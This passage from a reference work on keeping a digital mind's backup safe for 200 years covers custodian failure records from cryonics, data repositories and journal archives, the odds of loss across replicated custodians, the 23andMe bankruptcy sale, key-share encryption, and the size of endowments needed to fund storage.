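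Advance payment works only if the price covers the eventual cost. Alcor let long-standing members keep the lower funding minimums of earlier years, and according to *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation*, it mostly absorbed the losses while cases were few. Nobody had calculated what this would cost as the older members died. The organisation around the trust also needs a continuing income. Observer reports that service fees made up about 40% of Alcor's $4 million revenue in 2024, with the rest coming from donations and investment income. An Alcor newsletter, excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, describes an endowment for running costs as a future goal.

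### The record since

Later losses have been rare. Samuel Berkowitz, frozen in 1978, was the last person whose relatives paid for storage as they went and then gave it up. In 1983 they had him thawed and buried, although they had been offered free storage for his head alone. Because relatives could refuse such an offer, a contract for a backup should let a willing custodian take over before anybody is allowed to delete it.

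Perry notes that storing only the head has saved several cryonics patients whose money ran out, and that none of the early failures involved a head. A custodian of backups in financial trouble could similarly cut its replicas from seven to two. It is better to agree on such cuts in advance than to leave them to a board in a crisis.

Alcor says it has never lost a patient through the old system of payments from relatives, but it has lost one because of a will. In 1990 it froze a woman who had stated in her will, found later, that she did not want this. Her husband argued that she had revoked the will, but he lost, and in 1994 Alcor had to give up her body for burial.

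Alcor doesn't always keep everything it was asked to keep, either. Laurence Pilgeram had asked it to freeze all of his remains, whatever their condition. After he died in 2015, Alcor kept only his head, and his son received the rest as ashes. Alcor gave the son conflicting explanations, according to court records described in the Santa Barbara Independent. The custodian of a digital mind could make a similar saving by keeping the weights and discarding the memories stored outside them.

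Alcor had four people in storage in 1982, when it took over their care from Trans Time, and has about 250 now. If the number had grown steadily, that would make about 5,600 patient-years with one loss. At that rate, a patient would have a 96% chance of staying in custody for 200 years. This estimate is generous because most of the growth came later, so the actual number of patient-years is lower.

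But all of those patients depend on one organisation, so a single bankruptcy or court ruling could end storage for everyone. The record therefore covers only one custodian, which has lasted 44 years. By the rule of thumb from the beginning of this reference, we can be 95% confident only that its hazard is below 3/44, or about 7% a year, which is roughly the hazard of an ordinary listed company.

Alcor has had close calls too. In 1986 it and its partner lost their liability insurance, and their landlord told them to leave. In January 1988 a coroner's deputies and armed police raided Alcor's building in search of the head of Dora Kent, whose death they were investigating as a homicide. The head was safe only because someone had already moved it to a place that nobody has ever disclosed. Timelines Wiki reports that Alcor later won its lawsuits over the arrests and seizures.

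### Closed data repositories

Research data repositories, a larger group of custodians, are websites where scientists deposit data for others to check or reuse. Many depositors expect them to last indefinitely.

In *Disappearing repositories*, Dorothea Strecker and colleagues (2023) used re3data, an international registry of research data repositories, to find those that had closed, then looked for information on how each one had shut down. They identified 191 closed repositories, 6.2% of all those listed. The median age at closure was 12 years. About 44% of the closed repositories had moved their data to another repository, and 12% still gave limited access to their data. For at least 44%, or about 84 repositories, the researchers found neither a transfer nor continued access.

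The 12-year figure covers only repositories that closed, not the 94% still open, so it is not a half-life. Spread over the roughly ten years that the registry had existed, the 6.2% that closed come to about 0.6% a year. The true rate is probably higher, because many repositories had been listed for only part of that time and some small ones must have vanished without ever being listed. Even at 0.6%, a dataset would have only about a 49% chance of lasting 200 years, assuming that every move to another repository saved all the data.

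The researchers also found that information about closures is generally scarce. Several of them worked on the registry, so they knew its gaps well, but had a professional interest in showing that repositories need watching.

Biological databases have done worse. In *Longevity of Biological Databases*, Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015) checked on 326 databases 18 years after they were listed in a 1997 catalogue. About 62% were dead, 14% were still online but no longer updated, and 23% were active. If the yearly risk of going offline was constant, half were gone after about 13 years. Some of the lost sites' contents may survive in other databases, so the loss of data was probably smaller. Attwood and Ellis had both run such databases and knew how hard it was to fund them.

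The two studies' results differ partly because one covered repositories and the other biological databases. A repository often belongs to a library or a national institute, whereas a biological database often begins as one research group's project, on a grant that lasts a few years. When the grant ends or the professor retires, there may be nobody left who is responsible for the server.

### Articles with no second custodian

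Martin Paul Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, asked whether articles would survive the loss of their publisher. Most publishers register each article with the organisation Crossref, which gives it a permanent identifier. Eve randomly sampled up to 1,000 items from each Crossref member, 7,438,037 items in all, and looked for them in the records of the main preservation archives, including those that libraries share.

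He found 58% of the items in at least one archive and could not find 28%, or slightly over two million. He excluded the other 14% because they were too recent, weren't journal articles or lacked a usable date. Of the items he included, about a third had no confirmed archive copy. Only 204 publishers, less than 1%, had over 75% of their work in three or more archives. About a third of publishers seemed to have no adequate preservation arrangements.

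Eve measured how many articles seem to depend on a single custodian, not how many are lost. The publishers may still have these articles online, and he didn't check the collections of individual universities. The cap of 1,000 items also gives small publishers much more weight than they have in the literature as a whole, and large publishers tend to preserve their work better. Eve was working for Crossref, which has an interest in keeping its identifiers working.

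In *Open Is Not Forever*, Laakso, Matthias and Jahn (2021) found 174 free online journals that had vanished from the web between 2000 and 2019. The technology to copy a journal was cheap and familiar throughout that period, but nobody had arranged to copy these journals in time.

### Which failures could happen to a backup

The frozen people and the databases were both vulnerable when they relied on money that somebody had to keep renewing. Relatives lost interest, and grants ended. They were also vulnerable when they relied on one committed person, such as a teenage daughter in New York or the scientist who built a database. A client should expect both problems with a digital mind, and choosing better disks won't prevent either.

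Losses also repeatedly go unreported. The families of people at Chatsworth didn't learn for years what had happened in the vault, and researchers often can't find out why a repository closed or where its data went. The loss of a backup could be even harder to notice. Reporters who reached the Chatsworth vault in 1979 noticed the stench, but deleting a file leaves no such physical sign. A client can, however, test a file remotely with the random questions described earlier. Nobody could test Bedford without opening his capsule, and DeBlasio's trouble began when a capsule was opened.

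Unlike a frozen body, a backup on disks, glass or film does not need constant supplies. A capsule of the 1970s could run out of liquid nitrogen within weeks, so one missed delivery could end the patient's chance of revival. A backup could have survived many of the interruptions that destroyed the early patients.

The largest difference is that people can copy data but not bodies. When Bedford's body was moved, all of it was on the trailer. Custodians moving a backup can keep the old copy in place until the new one has passed its checks. If a relative withdraws one replica, the mind isn't lost as long as another custodian has its own.

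Extra copies give limited protection if nobody replaces the ones that are lost. Suppose a client in 1970 could have left a copy with each of five custodians as unreliable as the early cryonics societies, each with an independent 16 in 17 chance of losing it. The chance that at least one copy survived would have been only 26%. If the remaining custodians had made a new copy each time one of them failed, the person would have been lost only if all five failed within a short time of each other.

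## Spreading a backup over several custodians and handing it on

A group of custodians can last far longer than any of its members if someone keeps replacing the ones that fail. How much longer depends on how quickly each replacement arrives and whether a single event could destroy every copy.

### Five custodians with ten-year half-lives

Suppose five custodians each hold a complete replica. Each has a half-life of ten years, like an ordinary listed company, and they fail independently. When one fails, someone finds a new custodian and copies the backup to it from a surviving replica, which takes a year on average. We can work out the chance of losing everything within 200 years in five steps:

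1. A half-life of ten years means a hazard of 6.9% a year, or an average life of 14.4 years.
2. Each of the five places is therefore filled for 14.4 years on average and then empty for one. It is empty 1/15.4 of the time, or 6.5%.
3. Because the custodians fail independently, all five places are empty together for 0.065⁵ of the time, which is about 1.1 millionths.
4. That is a share of time, and we need a number of events. With five searches under way at once, each taking a year on average, the first would succeed after about a fifth of a year. Total gaps therefore begin at a rate of 1.1 millionths divided by 0.2, or 5.7 per million years.
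5. Over 200 years that comes to 0.0011, or about a 0.1% chance.

This is better than the 0.25% that the worked target allows for the custodian. A single custodian would need a half-life of about 120,000 years to do as well. If nobody replaced the five custodians, the chance that any would still exist after 200 years would be about five in a million.

If each replacement takes five years instead, each place is empty 26% of the time, and all five are empty together about 0.11% of the time. The first replacement would then take a year to arrive, so total gaps begin at a rate of 0.0011 a year. Over 200 years the expected number is 0.23, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.23), or about 20%. Making replacement five times slower therefore makes losing everything nearly 200 times as likely. The 20% estimate is slightly high because it assumes custodians can recover from a total loss and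 then lose everything again. An exact calculation gives 18%.

The same method gives the chance of total loss in 200 years for other numbers of custodians:

| Custodians | Replaced in 3 months | Replaced in 1 year | Replaced in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 15% | about 85% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.1% | about 20% |
| 7 | practically zero | 0.0007% | 2% |

Three custodians with quick replacement protect a backup slightly better than seven with slow replacement. A client with a limited budget should therefore pay for someone to watch the custodians before paying for a sixth or seventh custodian. Replacing a custodian within three months is hard if the backup is a petabyte, though, because copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about that long.

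All these figures assume that somebody notices each failure and acts on it. With one-year replacement, that person or organisation would have to find about 65 new custodians over 200 years, or one every three years. If this work stopped, the chance that all five existing custodians fail would be 3% within ten years, 24% within twenty and 51% within thirty. Sharing the job among the custodians is safer. Each custodian's contract could require it to check on the others, compare replicas with them in polls like those of LOCKSS, and help find a replacement when one disappears.

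A single event could also destroy all five replicas at once. If such events happen once in a thousand years on average, they alone give an 18% chance of loss in 200 years, however many replicas there are. Quick replacement doesn't reduce this risk, because no replica is left to copy. To keep the total risk within 0.25%, such events would have to happen less than once in about 145,000 years.

### What makes custodians independent

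Five custodians are only as independent as the things they rely on. A client should compare them on at least six points:

| What they might share | What could end every replica | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Country | A war, or a law that orders deletion | Governments that are unlikely to fall or change policy together |
| Owner | A sale or bankruptcy of the parent company | Different ultimate owners, not just different company names |
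| Funder | One donor withdraws or one fund collapses | A separate source of money for each custodian |
| Software | A bad update or a hidden flaw | Programs written by different teams, with updates at different times |
| Staff | One administrator's mistake or sabotage | Nobody who can alter more than one replica |
| Storage medium | A factory fault, or the loss of the only reading machine | A mixture, such as disks and tape |

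LOCKSS distinguishes between distributed and decentralised archives. A distributed archive keeps its copies in different places, but one organisation or one set of staff may still control them all, whereas nobody controls all the copies in a decentralised archive.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, kept duplicates of its systems in two locations to guard against a failure at either. Both were on Google Cloud under one subscription, so UniSuper lost both when Google deleted the subscription by mistake in May 2024. It also had backups with another company, which helped it recover.

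Independence can also disappear after the client has checked for it. Nearly half of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted were mergers or acquisitions, so one of the five custodians may easily buy another. If two of them come under one owner and would fail together, the backup has only four independent custodians, and the chance of losing it in 200 years rises from 0.1% to 1.4%. Every audit would still pass, because no replica has been lost. The contracts should therefore require custodians to report any change of owner, main funder or software supplier, and someone should treat a merger between two custodians as the loss of one of them.

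### Journal archives and their trigger events

Libraries and publishers already run shared archives that take over when a publisher stops providing access. One of these, CLOCKSS, began full operation in 2008. According to its *FAQs*, twelve libraries in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region each keep a complete copy of its collection, which CLOCKSS puts at 64 million journal articles and 571,545 books from 829 publishers. Portico, a separate archive, does similar work.

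Both are mostly dark archives, which means that they hold material without letting readers see it. Access opens only after a trigger event. Portico's *Triggered content* lists four:

- The publisher closes.
- It discontinues the title.
- It stops offering the back issues.
- Its website suffers a catastrophic failure that lasts more than 90 days.

None of these events is enough if a successor still provides the material. CLOCKSS has nearly the same four events, but it requires a technical failure to be permanent and doesn't set a number of days. Its board decides whether an event has happened.

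The archives have used these rules fairly often. CLOCKSS counts 82 triggered titles, between four and five a year since 2008, and Portico lists about 240. Most of Portico's are free to read, and the others are open to participating libraries. The two lists may overlap, and they greatly undercount the publishers that have failed or sold their business, because a title that passes smoothly to a new publisher is never triggered.

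The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* stopped publishing in 2023 after 50 years. Its back issues disappeared from the publisher's website and no one else offered them, so even current subscribers lost access. In June 2024, the University of Edinburgh and Stanford restored access by each putting all 106 volumes online from their CLOCKSS copies (Reich and Rosenthal, *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*, 2025).

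An older journal, the *Online Journal of Current Clinical Trials*, fared worse. It was one of the first scientific journals on the internet, begun in 1992 and sold two years later. After further changes of owner it closed and went offline, according to Knowledgespeak's *Portico announces the trigger of one of the first scientific e-journals*. Portico took up the case only after a librarian raised it, and some articles were never found. Each new owner had presumably received the journal intact, but none had a strong reason to keep it.

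The custodian of a mind's backup could copy much of this design. When publishers join CLOCKSS, they grant it the right to release their work, so nobody later has to negotiate with a bankrupt company or find out who inherited its rights. A client should likewise make each custodian agree at the start that the others may take over. The agreement should specify which events trigger a handover and who declares them.

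Two of the journal archives' rules would need changing for a mind. A trigger should send the replica to a new custodian instead of opening it to the public. A trigger should also occur when a successor owns the rights but neglects the backup or refuses to restore it. Under the archives' current rules, the existence of a successor can prevent a trigger.

Although CLOCKSS's twelve libraries are in different places, they all run LOCKSS software under one board. Reich and Rosenthal report that publishers supply 70% of the money and that the libraries' share is shrinking. If a few large publishers decided they no longer needed the archive, all twelve copies would lose most of their funding in the same year. The libraries might well keep their copies, since many have lasted longer than the publishers, but they would have to find new money to run the system.

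CLOCKSS advises publishers to use at least three archives and says that each extra one roughly halves the risk of loss, but it doesn't show where that figure comes from. In the calculation above, each extra custodian cuts the risk by a factor of about eleven when replacement takes a year. Halving would make sense if most losses came from causes that several archives share, and it may be the more realistic figure for a client to plan with.

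### Succession plans and certification

Along with a mind's backup, a new custodian needs the instructions and software for running the mind, the money set aside for its storage, and a clear statement of who may order a restore. If possible, it should also hire some of the old custodian's staff, who will know things that nobody wrote down.

The main standards for digital archives require some of this in advance. ISO 16363, an international standard for auditing digital repositories, requires a formal succession plan, contingency plans or an escrow arrangement, in which a third party holds what a successor would need. These must cover both the repository's closure and a substantial change of purpose by the organisation that governs or funds it. The repository must also watch for signs that it is time to use the plan. CoreTrustSeal, a simpler certificate for research data repositories, requires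 a plan for keeping the data accessible and preserved if the service can't continue. The repository assesses itself, and outside experts review the evidence.

An auditor can check that a succession plan exists and that the named successor has signed it, but not that the successor will still exist when needed. If a custodian and its successor have the same constant risk of closing, the successor has a 50% chance of closing first. With three named successors, the chance that at least one outlasts the custodian is 75%. The plan therefore needs regular renewal, and a successor that already holds a replica is much better than one that has only promised to accept one.

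Certification has also failed to keep shared arrangements going. In 2012 American universities founded the Digital Preservation Network to keep copies of scholarly data at several institutions. Two of its founding partners, Chronopolis and HathiTrust, had passed audits by the Center for Research Libraries under TRAC, the checklist from which ISO 16363 developed. The network closed in 2018 after losing members. The audits covered how well each partner ran its own archive, but passing them couldn't make universities keep paying for the network.

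CLOCKSS says it has its own succession plan and the highest score the Center has ever awarded. Both are good signs, but a high score is evidence of an archive's current practice, and a client needs the archive to survive changes that no auditor has seen.

### The 23andMe bankruptcy

The genetic testing company 23andMe is a recent example of what can happen to very personal data when its custodian becomes insolvent. It stored customers' saliva samples and DNA results. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held genetic data on more than 15 million people, and it put nearly everything it owned up for sale, including that data.

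The *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri describes the auction. Bidding opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million, but the court then allowed a further round. TTAM Research Institute, a new non-profit run and funded by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, won that round with $305 million.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. In *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), many of them argued that the company had no right to sell a customer's genetic data without that person's express consent. They pointed out that a stored genome is "effectively eternal" and could stay in corporate hands long after the customer and later generations had died. The company replied that its privacy statement had warned since 2007 that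 data might pass to a buyer. Elsewhere, however, its website had assured customers that they were in control.

Most of the states settled or dropped their active opposition, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale over their objections on 27 June 2025, and it closed on 14 July, according to ElevenFlo, which tracks bankruptcy cases.

The data passed on under these terms:

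- TTAM kept the company's privacy policy, and customers kept the right to delete their data or withdraw from research permanently.
- It agreed not to share personal information with insurers.
- It accepted limits on future mergers, bankruptcies and sales of assets.
- It agreed to obey privacy laws even where its non-profit status might exempt it.
- It planned to set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days.

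TTAM also offered jobs to all of 23andMe's employees. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing. The data of the remaining customers, about 13 million, went to TTAM whether or not they had heard about the sale.

California continued to challenge the sale, but a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the state had no standing to do so (Atkins, 2026, *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge*). The following month, California accepted $6 million to settle both this dispute and a lawsuit over an earlier data breach, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026). The settlement still needed court approval when the state announced it.

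For most customers this was a fairly good result, because the data stayed together with a buyer who knew the business. But that depended on a wealthy founder who wanted her company back. Walsh knew of only one other bankrupt company that had sold genetic data this way, Invitae in 2024, and nobody had objected to that sale on privacy grounds.

### A backup as a company asset

A mind's backup could be part of a similar auction. One danger is that someone might pay a great deal for a skilled mind that they hoped to put to work. Another is that nobody would want the backup and the bankruptcy trustee would abandon it, which American law allows when property costs more to keep than it would sell for.

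The client's best protection is to keep the backup from becoming the custodian's property. 23andMe had argued that bankruptcy law overrode the states' restrictions on selling personal data. Judge Walsh disagreed, because a bankrupt company can't sell more than it owned, but he approved the sale because he read the state laws as allowing it. An earlier ruling that he relied on applied the same principle to a farm cooperative's bylaws, which required its board to consent to certain sales. A client could therefore keep ownership of the backup, or give it to a trust, and allow the custodian to transfer it only if the mind's chosen agent agrees.

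The contract should restrict every transfer of the backup, not only one in bankruptcy, because American bankruptcy law overrides some rules that take property away from a company for being insolvent. It should also cover changes of control, since a contract that only forbids moving the backup gives no protection against a new owner who leaves it where it is. If Walsh had ruled the other way, TTAM could have become the owner of the reorganised 23andMe, and the state laws on transfers would not have applied because the data would never have left the company. That route would have taken several months and cost perhaps $20 million.

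Non-profit custodians have one advantage here. In bankruptcy they can sell property only in accordance with the ordinary laws that govern such transfers.

Some protections that suit genetic data would be disastrous for a mind. The court-appointed privacy expert, Neil Richards, suggested deleting the accounts of customers who didn't log in for years or answer emails, to protect people who had died. The same rule would delete a paused mind, which can't log in or answer emails. Customers who worried about the sale could protect themselves by deleting their data, but deletion is the worst outcome for a mind whose only replica is with that custodian.

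Richards also wanted TTAM to promise never to use the data against a customer's best interests. Walsh thought this would protect people well but declined to order it, because nobody had settled who would decide what the promise required, who could sue over it, or which tribunal would hear the case. A client should settle those questions in the contract while the custodian is solvent.

Suing a custodian after it fails is much less useful. The states had $150 million in approved claims over 23andMe's data breach, but limited funds reduced their recovery to $18 million, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026).

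### More copies, more chances of theft

Each additional custodian gives someone another opportunity to steal the mind or run it without its consent. A thief needs only one copy, whereas the backup is lost only if every replica fails. If each custodian has a 0.1% chance each year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft over 200 years is 18% with one custodian and 63% with five.

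Replacing custodians adds to the exposure. With five places and a year to replace each custodian that leaves, about 70 organisations would hold the backup over the 200 years. Each one that leaves should delete its replica, but nobody can prove that it has no other copy. If each has a 1% chance of keeping one, deliberately or on a forgotten disk, the chance that at least one copy is left behind is about even.

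A theft may also go unnoticed. In 2023 hackers took data on nearly 7 million 23andMe customers. They had been in the company's systems for five months, and the company began to investigate only when the data appeared for sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *23andMe to pay $6 million to settle allegations* (2026). Audits would have found nothing wrong, because copying a file doesn't change it. Changing a password wouldn't make a stolen mind safe, because whoever has the copy could still run it thousands of times, in private, for as long as they liked.

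The risk of being run by strangers is a serious argument for fewer custodians. A mind that fears this more than extinction might reasonably choose two or three, or even one.

The usual reply is to encrypt the backup. The custodians then hold only scrambled data, and other people hold the key, split into shares as described earlier. A thief would need both a replica and enough shares. Adding a sixth or seventh custodian hardly helps the thief, because each has the same unreadable file. Encryption therefore removes most of the conflict between safety from loss and safety from theft, but it doesn't protect the mind during restoration or if the cipher is later broken.

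The drawback is that the key can be lost, and splitting it into shares makes that likely. Suppose five people or organisations hold shares, any three of which can rebuild the key. The holders have the same ten-year half-life as the custodians, and each takes a year to replace. The key is lost if three holders are missing at once, while the replicas are lost only if all five custodians are. The chance of losing the key within 200 years is about 72%, compared with 0.1% for the replicas.

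Shares are tiny, so replacing them can be much faster than copying a petabyte. If someone notices each missing holder and appoints a new one within a week on average, the chance of losing the key falls to 0.07%. That would require someone to stay in frequent contact with every holder and maintain a list of people ready to step in for two centuries.

The client could instead change the number of shares. If there are seven and any two can rebuild the key, the chance of losing the key is only 0.06% with a replacement time of one year. But then two dishonest holders could decrypt the mind together. Requiring three of the seven shares would mean that three holders had to collude, but it would raise the chance of losing the key to 2%.

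## Paying for storage over centuries

Such a scheme must pay every custodian and key holder for two hundred years. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with paper, which can sit in a box for decades without funding. Digital data needs continual care, and therefore continual funding. Disks on a shelf may survive a few years without it, but a rented copy may not last a few months, because a storage company has little reason to keep data for a customer who has stopped paying.

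They describe three ways to pay for long-term storage:

- **Rent.** The client pays every month. The company can raise the price, and one bad year for the client can mean permanent loss.
- **Earnings from the data.** Google, for example, stores old email for free and shows advertisements to people who read it. A paused mind earns nothing unless someone wakes it and puts it to work, which is one of the things a client wants to prevent.
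- **An endowment.** The client hands over a sum with the data, and the custodian invests it and pays the bills from the returns and, if necessary, the capital.

Rosenthal and colleagues think none of the three has the properties a customer would like. But only an endowment can keep funding storage after outside payments stop. Cryonics organisations turned to endowments for this reason, after relatives stopped sending money.

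### How large an endowment

Suppose storage costs c this year and the cost falls by a fraction k every year. The endowment earns a return r. Both rates are adjusted for inflation.

The client pays the first bill, c, at once. Next year's bill is c(1 − k), but a smaller sum set aside today, c(1 − k)/(1 + r), will grow to cover it. Each later year multiplies the sum needed by the same factor, q = (1 − k)/(1 + r). Adding up all the years gives

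endowment = c(1 + q + q² + …) = c / (1 − q) = c(1 + r) / (r + k).

This table gives the endowment as a multiple of the first year's cost:

| Yearly change in cost | Return 1% | Return 3% | Return 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 40% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Falls 20% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Falls 3% | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| No change | 101 | 34 | 21 |
| Rises 1% | no sum is enough | 52 | 26 |

When storage costs fall quickly, most of the money goes on the first few bills, so the return on the fund's investments hardly matters. When costs stop falling, the fund needs many times more money and depends heavily on that return.

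Backblaze raised its standard price from $6 to $6.95 per terabyte a month on 1 May 2026, which makes $83,400 a year for a petabyte. Seven replicas, held by different companies at about the same price, would cost $583,800 a year. At a 3% return, the endowment would need to be $2.6 million if costs fall by 20% a year, $10 million if they fall by 3%, and $20 million if they don't fall at all.

Amazon's lowest archive tier is cheaper. It costs $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*, or about $11,900 a year for a petabyte. Reading the data costs extra. Rosenthal estimates in *Internet Archive's Storage* (2026) that writing a petabyte to Amazon's Glacier, keeping it for ten years and reading it out once would cost just under $160,000. At the storage price above, about a quarter of that is for writing and reading. A client who chose this tier for every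 replica would save a great deal of money, but the read charges would be a reason to skip audits, and the client would depend on a single company.

### Choosing a rate for the fall in costs

For about thirty years, disk prices fell by at least 30% a year. The underlying trend, which engineers call Kryder's law, was that the number of bits that fit on a given area of disk roughly doubled every two years. A client who relied on this trend could endow storage for three or four times the first year's cost.

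Prices have fallen much more slowly for customers who rent storage. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the main cloud companies had cut their standard prices by at most 3% a year up to 2012. They explain that customers have to pay to get their data out when they leave, so the companies don't need to compete hard on price. Amazon's cheapest tier still costs $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, the same as when it launched (AWS 2019). American consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since then, so the tier's real price has fallen by 3% or 4% a year. For a customer who rents, an annual price decline of 3% seems a more sensible assumption than 20%, and $10 million a more sensible endowment than $2.6 million.

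A custodian that owns its disks benefits more from cheaper ones, but it also pays for staff and electricity. Suppose disks are half of its costs and get 20% cheaper each year, while staff and electricity are the other half and rise by 1%. At a 3% return, the endowment must be 28 times the first year's cost. More than nine-tenths of that is for staff and electricity, so the custodian would need a large endowment even if disks were free.

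### The 2012 simulations

The formula treats r and k as constants. Rosenthal and colleagues thought this was a serious mistake, because an average interest rate hides long periods of low returns, and a fund that runs out during one of them can't recover later. So they simulated many possible futures.

Their long-term model follows one unit of data for a century as it moves from one storage device to the next, taking up a smaller share of each. The custodian replaces a device after four years, or sooner if a new one is cheap enough to justify the move. The endowment pays for the devices, their running costs and the moves. The remaining money earns interest at rates that vary as they did for inflation-protected US government bonds over the previous twenty years. The researchers ran the simulation repeatedly to estimate the chance that a given endowment would last 100 years.

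With disk prices falling by 25% a year, that chance rose from 0% to 100% as the endowment grew by only about a tenth. A client who knew how fast prices would fall could therefore buy near-certainty by adding a small margin. But when the researchers varied the rate, the endowment needed for a 98% chance barely changed at the high rates of the past and rose steeply at low ones. The formula shows the same pattern. Slowing the yearly fall from 40% to 20% less than doubles the endowment, while slowing it from 20% to zero multiplies it by almost eight.

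They also simulated a one-year doubling of device prices. The spike did little harm when prices were otherwise falling fast, but it had a large effect when they were falling slowly, and the effect was worst when the devices were just due for replacement. They had in mind the 2011 floods in Thailand, which destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity for making disks. Prices doubled almost overnight and had still not come back down in 2012.

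Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues warned that they hadn't checked these prototypes against real archives, so the way the endowment changes is more trustworthy than its size. The simulations in their poster, *Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage*, covered a single replica. A 98% chance of having enough money for 100 years is also well short of the target in the worked example.

Their forecast of a slowdown has held up. *Modeling the Future of Archival Storage Systems* (Byron, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the same university group, found that disk, tape and solid-state storage were all improving more slowly than they used to.

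Rosenthal has since put a simpler model online for anyone to use. The user enters the price, capacity, working life and failure rate of a disk, the cost of the surrounding equipment, the yearly running costs, the number of copies and the interest rate. The model calculates the endowment needed to store a terabyte "forever", which it defines as 100 years, so a fund with exactly that sum would be empty in year 100. If costs stay flat, funding a second century adds only 5% to the endowment at a 3% return, because the money has so long to grow, and 37% at a 1% return.

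The model leaves out price spikes and periods of negative interest. It also leaves out the costs of taking in the data and giving people access to it, which Rosenthal suggests covering by tripling the result. That rule comes from libraries, which process many separate items and serve readers. A mind's custodian takes in one very large file and has no readers, but has to keep old software working and test it, so the right multiple could be quite different.

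### The drive shortage of 2026

Disk prices began to climb around October 2025, as companies building AI data centres bought up the supply. Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months* gives an average rise of 46% between September and January, with one 24-terabyte drive going from €386 to €602. By September 2026, external drives cost more than twice as much as they had less than a year before, according to Brosdahl's *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year* (2026).

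Buyers who had the money could not always get hard drives. Heise's *WD and Seagate confirm* reports that Western Digital and Seagate, two of the three remaining hard drive manufacturers, had sold all or nearly all of their 2026 production early that year, mostly to the largest cloud companies.

The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages and other material, holds over 210 petabytes and adds more than 100 terabytes a day. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, told the news site 404 Media that the 28 to 30 terabyte drives it prefers were "just not available or at very high price" (Slashdot's *AI Hard Drive Shortage Makes Archiving the Internet Harder* quotes the interview). The Archive worked around the shortage and asked manufacturers for help. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it was using its existing machines for longer. A custodian of backups could also do that for a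 few years, but more of its disks would fail.

A mind's backup doesn't grow, so its custodian needs far fewer new drives than the Archive. But unlike the Archive, a custodian funded only by an endowment can't ask donors for more money.

Suppose that the whole cost of storage doubles five years after the deposit, and then falls from the higher level at its old rate. The fund held exactly enough for the remaining bills, so it now has half of what it needs. The table shows the result for the seven replicas, at a 3% return:

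| Expected yearly fall in cost | Original endowment | Endowment that would have covered the doubling | Full yearly bills the original can still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.6 million | $3.4 million | 2 |
| 3% | $10.0 million | $17.4 million | 11 |
| None | $20.0 million | $37.3 million | 23 |

The client who expected costs to fall quickly gets into financial trouble first, because his fund started so small. He also could have protected himself for the least money, an extra $740,000 at the start.

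Drive prices doubled in 2026, but storage companies raised their prices much less. Backblaze's rose by 16%. Storadera, a European storage company, went from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte, or 14%, although its chief executive says large drives had more than tripled in price (Kannisto (2026), in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*). Drives account for only a modest part of what these companies charge. Enough 24-terabyte drives for a petabyte cost about €25,300 even at the January price, or about €5,000 a year over five years. The companies also replace their drives gradually, so they may still pass on more of the increase.

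Even 16% matters when a fund has no margin. A client who endowed the seven replicas at the old price in April 2026, expecting prices to fall 3% a year, would have been about $1.4 million short in May.

Seven custodians give no protection against this kind of shock because they all buy drives from the same three manufacturers, even if they have different owners, governments and software. Backblaze raised its price in May, Wasabi (2026) in July and Storadera in August. The manufacturers also share suppliers. Large drives contain helium, and *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Iranian missiles hit an industrial complex in Qatar, which produces a third of the world's supply.

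Besides its financial cost, a shortage slows the replacement of failed custodians, and the whole group's safety depends on replacing them.

Long contracts give some protection against price increases. Backblaze and Wasabi both left existing fixed-term contracts at the old price until renewal. If the client staggers the renewal dates, the custodians at least won't all ask for more money in the same year. Buying spare drives when they are cheap would help with both the price and the wait for new ones.

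### Sellers of permanent storage

Some organisations already offer to store data for ever for a single payment. King, in *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model*, calls this "Pay Once, Store Eternally" and warns against treating it like a pension scheme, in which new members' contributions pay for the retired. A pension stops when its holder dies, but old data must be stored indefinitely. A service that relies on new deposits to pay for old ones is safe only while deposits keep growing or costs keep falling, and he thinks costs must eventually level off.

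Permanent.org, an American non-profit, stores personal files for a one-off fee, which it invests. *How our endowment works* (Friedman, 2018) uses the example of a fee of about $10 per gigabyte, when ordinary cloud storage cost about a cent per gigabyte a month. The fee is 83 times the yearly cost, so a return of 1.2% after inflation would cover that cost even if storage never became cheaper. By the formula, this is a cautious price. At the same rate, storing a petabyte would cost $10 million.

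The fee also has to pay for several copies, conversion to new formats and the organisation itself, and Friedman doesn't say how large the fund is or what happens if it runs short. The promise to keep files "for life, and beyond" depends on one small charity surviving.

Arweave, a network designed by Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues, tries to keep data without relying on any organisation. Independent operators, called miners, store the data and earn the network's digital token. A customer pays once. About 5% of the fee goes to miners immediately and the rest goes into a reserve that pays them over time, according to Permaweb Journal, which promotes the network. The fee is meant to cover 200 years of storage at today's cost. If costs fall by only 0.5% a year, Permaweb Journal says, the reserve will never run out. This matches the endowment formula, which gives exactly 200 times the yearly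 cost when r = 0 and k = 0.5%.

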